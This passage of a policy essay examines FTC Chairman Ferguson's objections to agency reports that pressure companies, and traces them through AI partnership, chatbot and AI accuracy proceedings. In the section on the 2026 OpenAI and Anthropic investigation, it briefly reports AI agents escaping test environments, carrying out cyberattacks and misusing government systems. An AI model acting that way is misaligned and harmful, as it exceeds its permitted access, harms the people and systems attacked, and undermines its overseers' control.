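Staff wrote that properly assessing competition would require more facts about specific cases than they had gathered, including information from companies that had not received orders. It would also require a broader study of market conditions and established antitrust principles, such as those in the 2023 Merger Guidelines, which set out how the US agencies assess mergers. Investigators would have to compare the sensitive information a provider learns through a partnership with what other providers can find out. Staff did not assume that the findings would be unfavourable, and noted that a partnership can sometimes be preferable to a merger.

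Useful evidence on switching costs would include the prices OpenAI and Anthropic paid, the offers they received from other cloud providers, and what it cost them to move their work. The companies keep most of this confidential, so public announcements will probably never settle the matter.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed all three partnerships and had decided by March 2025 that none qualified for investigation under British merger law, so it never ruled on whether they harmed competition either.

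## When an agency report works as regulation

Ferguson objected to Section 5 of the AI partnerships report because he thought staff lacked the evidence for it. In September 2024, he had objected that staff were using the FTC's social media report to regulate companies without making a rule. The two objections are easy to confuse because both times he voted to publish the report and dissented from part of it.

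### Advice from an agency that can sue

Ferguson made this argument at the end of his September 2024 statement. He accepted that the FTC may recommend new laws to Congress and the states, which he called an important part of its 6(b) work. He supported the social media report's call for a federal privacy law, depending on the details. But he rejected a long list of things that staff said companies "should" do, such as testing their AI more strictly and being more open about whether they train it on consumers' data.

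Ferguson agreed with some of this advice but thought the FTC should not be giving it. Congress had told the agency to become expert in enforcing certain laws, so in his view it could tell companies only how to comply with those laws. On anything else, he wrote, the opinion of Washington officials was probably worth less than the average American's.

Ferguson also thought the advice was coercive. A company can safely ignore a think tank's advice, but the FTC can investigate the company and ask a court for injunctions and civil penalties. He therefore expected any reasonable company to read "should" as a threat. He called such advice "sub-regulatory guidance", meaning agency advice that is not a binding rule but may press firms to comply.

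This kind of pressure lets an agency avoid the usual checks. The FTC has to go through rulemaking to bind a whole industry, and defend the rule in court if someone challenges it. It has to prove a case to punish a single company. Ferguson suggested that the Democratic majority preferred recommendations because its rules had done badly in court. A federal court in Texas had already set aside the FTC's ban on noncompete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a competitor.

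FTC staff said in a footnote that they did not mean to imply that ignoring the recommendations would violate Section 5 of the FTC Act. Ferguson thought this disclaimer made no difference, because the agency could sue regardless of what its staff had intended.

Ferguson was right that a disclaimer cannot remove the cost of an investigation, which a company bears even if it wins. But one of his examples of a threat was poor. He quoted a warning that certain conduct "will not help companies avoid liability", which referred to companies that wilfully ignore child users and to liability under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The FTC enforces that law, and by his own test it may tell companies how to comply with it. His real disagreement was about what the law means. The Act covers general-audience services only if they have "actual knowledge" that a user is under thirteen, and he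 doubted that a guess based on the user's data was enough. His argument works better against the advice on testing AI, which staff did not tie to any particular law.

### How far the argument reaches the AI report

In Section 5 of the AI partnerships report, staff described how the deals might affect computing power, switching costs and sensitive information. They did not list changes the companies should make, such as Microsoft giving up its exclusive contract or Amazon selling its shares in Anthropic. Ferguson's January 2025 statement accordingly does not mention coercion, and it cites his 2024 statement only for his views on AI policy.

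| FTC publication | Ferguson's vote | His main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Social media report, September 2024 | For publication, with a partial dissent | Advice to companies exceeded the FTC's authority and worked as a threat |
| AI partnerships report, 17 January 2025 | For publication, with a dissent from Section 5 | Staff speculated beyond what a quick, narrow study could support |
| Surveillance-pricing summaries, 17 January 2025 | Against publication | Staff had not finished gathering the facts |

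A broader version of the coercion argument could still apply to Section 5. If companies obey a "should" because they fear an investigation, they may also react to a list of the FTC's concerns. A cloud provider that reads about the risks of exclusive contracts might drop its own without being asked. Squire Patton Boggs treated the report as a guide to future enforcement even though staff gave no instructions.

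But this version could also condemn Section 4, which Ferguson supported, because that section describes the same contracts and might put the same pressure on the companies. If any pressure were enough to condemn a report, the FTC could hardly publish a study of a company it has the power to sue. The distinction Ferguson actually drew, between describing conduct and telling companies how to behave, is easier to apply, though it leaves some of the pressure in place.

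### The publication he voted against

On the day of the AI report, the FTC also released early results from a study of surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to set different prices for different customers. Ferguson had supported opening that study in July 2024, but he voted against publishing the results.

His main reason was that the work was unfinished. The study was less than six months old, and staff were still collecting information when they published "research summaries" based on a couple of months of submissions. The summaries offered first impressions and hypothetical examples, and staff wrote that much more work remained, particularly on how these practices affected prices. Ferguson accused the outgoing Democrats of rushing to issue one more press release before Trump's inauguration.

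Ferguson also worried that companies might cooperate less with future studies if they feared that the FTC would release damaging information before they had handed over everything relevant and discussed it with staff. The FTC can compel answers to a 6(b) order, which limits the problem. But a company that distrusts the agency can still contest the order or answer as narrowly as possible, and staff would learn less.

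Timing alone cannot explain why Ferguson treated the two publications differently, since both came out three days before the inauguration. He was angry about the timing in general, and on 16 January he had refused to take part in a closed Commission meeting and called the Democrats' last-minute work "a direct affront to democracy".

The better explanation is that the AI report was finished. The companies had stopped submitting material in September 2024, and staff had written a full account of the partnerships' terms. Most of the report would remain without Section 5, but the pricing summaries had no comparable body of completed findings. The difference is partly one of degree, because the AI study also left important questions open. Ferguson did not oppose every interim report. The FTC lists his concurring statement on its second interim report about pharmacy benefit managers, also from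 January 2025.

### The case for publishing

Some of the best evidence that FTC studies are useful comes from a footnote in Ferguson's 2024 statement, which cites a 1981 FTC history of the agency's reports. According to that history, the FTC's study of the grain trade influenced the Grain Futures Act, and its study of chain stores led to the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which limits a supplier's freedom to charge competing shops different prices. A 1977 study of prescription drugs helped the FTC comment on draft legislation and support challenges to state laws on substituting one drug for another.

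These examples support publishing facts and proposing laws, both of which Ferguson accepts, but they do not show that the FTC also needs to tell companies what to do. In each case, the study mattered because lawmakers or officials acted on it through the normal legal process.

Someone who wanted the FTC to go further could point out that the normal process is slow. By the time investigators can prove that a contract has trapped a customer, the customer may have signed another one for ten years. An early warning gives Congress time to ask questions and other companies a reason to negotiate more carefully. This is a good argument for Section 5 of the AI report, if readers notice how tentative that section is. It is a weaker argument for a list of recommendations, because the FTC can warn about a possible harm without prescribing a remedy.

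Advice can also be fairer than silence, because a company would usually rather learn the agency's reading of a law from a document than from a lawsuit. Ferguson's test allows such advice if it concerns a law the FTC enforces. But he said little about who decides when the agency's reading of that law is new and disputed, a problem he has had to deal with as chairman.

### The chatbot study

Ferguson's first major AI study as chairman followed his principles closely. In September 2025, the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions (FTC, 2025). It asked how the companies test for harm to children and teenagers, limit young people's use of the chatbots, make money from engagement and handle what users tell the chatbots. The commissioners voted 3-0 to issue the orders, and Ferguson said the study would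 help the agency understand what the companies were doing to protect children.

In April 2026, Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing* listed the study's results among the things to watch for. The report was still forthcoming on 23 June, when MLex (2026) published comments from Ferguson. He hoped it would give lawmakers better evidence than anecdotes and high-profile incidents. He also said the study would inform the FTC's enforcement strategy, though he signalled a cautious approach at first.

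In 2024, Ferguson recommended using a study to inform Congress, and in January 2025 he demanded that the FTC finish the study before publishing anything. The orders themselves have already been of some use to lawmakers. Scott and Gillibrand's *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots* (2026) takes its definition of generative AI from one of them. The letter discusses how ageing affects the brain, while the FTC's announcement focused on children and teenagers.

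However, waiting for a thorough report can mean that it arrives after the people it was meant to inform have made up their minds. Lawmakers were already eager to restrict companion chatbots in June. On 14 October a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The inquiry that became public in late September 2026 is a different kind of proceeding. An FTC official confirmed it on 30 September, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). METR evaluates the safety of AI models. *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the inquiry began that summer and concerns the risk that the companies' technology poses to consumers. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported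 incidents in which their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena used to gather evidence for possible lawsuits. Each was more than fifty pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations later. The request for marketing material suggests the agency wants to compare what the companies said about safety with what they did.

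This fits Ferguson's 2024 position fairly well. He had written that if the FTC believes the law requires something of a company, it should make a rule or bring a case and defend it in court. A civil investigative demand is an early step towards a case. He had also said the law should apply the same way whether or not AI is involved. Misleading consumers about a product's safety can be illegal for any company.

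His public comments fit less well. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) reported on 28 September that Ferguson had warned that the people who operate an AI system are accountable for what it does. That is consistent with his earlier view that existing law should treat a software decision much like a human one. But Curi also reported that Ferguson had echoed other officials' view that companies should not release AI systems that aren't safe. There he was saying what companies should do while heading an agency that was investigating them. Unless he can tie that statement to a specific legal duty, his own 2024 argument applies to it.

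Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force. In early October, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had misused government systems, the task force announced that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and fix them. The FTC did not issue this mandate, so it does not directly test his view of the agency's powers. But the new task force responded very quickly, without the public rulemaking he had wanted the FTC to use before telling an industry what to do.

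### A policy statement of his own

The policy statement that the FTC proposed on 1 July 2026 conflicts most clearly with Ferguson's 2024 argument. Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to explain how the ban on deception applies to state laws that make companies alter truthful AI outputs. The FTC proposed that an AI company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's answers for ideological purposes without telling them, because consumers expect objective and accurate answers. The agency also argued that federal law overrides Colorado's AI law where the two conflict.

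The full text, the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), warned that a company could break federal law by steering its AI this way, even to obey a state law. The company could avoid this by truthfully disclosing the model's aims, but its statements "would need to make clear" that it was putting other objectives ahead of what consumers wanted or expected. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that companies would have to make these disclosures repeatedly and conspicuously.

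In Ferguson's defence, the document concerns a law that the FTC enforces, whereas the social media report also gave advice unconnected to any such law. The agency invited comments for a month and has apparently not adopted a final version. A company that disagrees could contest the theory in court if the FTC sued.

But Ferguson's 2024 complaint was that agencies use documents like this to change behaviour without having to win in court. In support, he cited among other sources his own July 2024 dissent from an FTC policy statement on franchise contracts, which he described as explaining why sub-regulatory guidance is illegitimate. The reaction to the AI proposal shows how this can happen. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) acknowledged that the statement was only a proposal, but still advised AI companies to consider whether their public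 claims, internal documents and disclosures were consistent with it. The law firm's clients could start changing their practices before the FTC had adopted anything.

Ferguson's other objections could also be made to the proposal. He had criticised the pricing summaries for relying on hypothetical examples, and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026) found that all but one of the examples in the AI proposal were hypothetical. The exception was an ordinary case about a company that had exaggerated what its AI tool could do. In 2024 Ferguson had also accused FTC staff of using "novel, dubious theories" against social media companies. In *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) called the proposal's theory of deception novel and complained that the FTC had not identified one deceived consumer.

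Other critics disputed the substance. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the judge of what is true. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argued that the FTC had misunderstood how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Defining "accurate" is a serious problem for a theory that depends on consumers' expectations. People may well expect a chatbot to get a date right, but they are less likely to agree on what counts as an accurate answer to a political question.

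The Commission approved the proposal 2-0. Ferguson and Mark Meador were the only members left after Trump fired the Democrats in 2025, as Lima-Strong noted in *Transcript* (2026).
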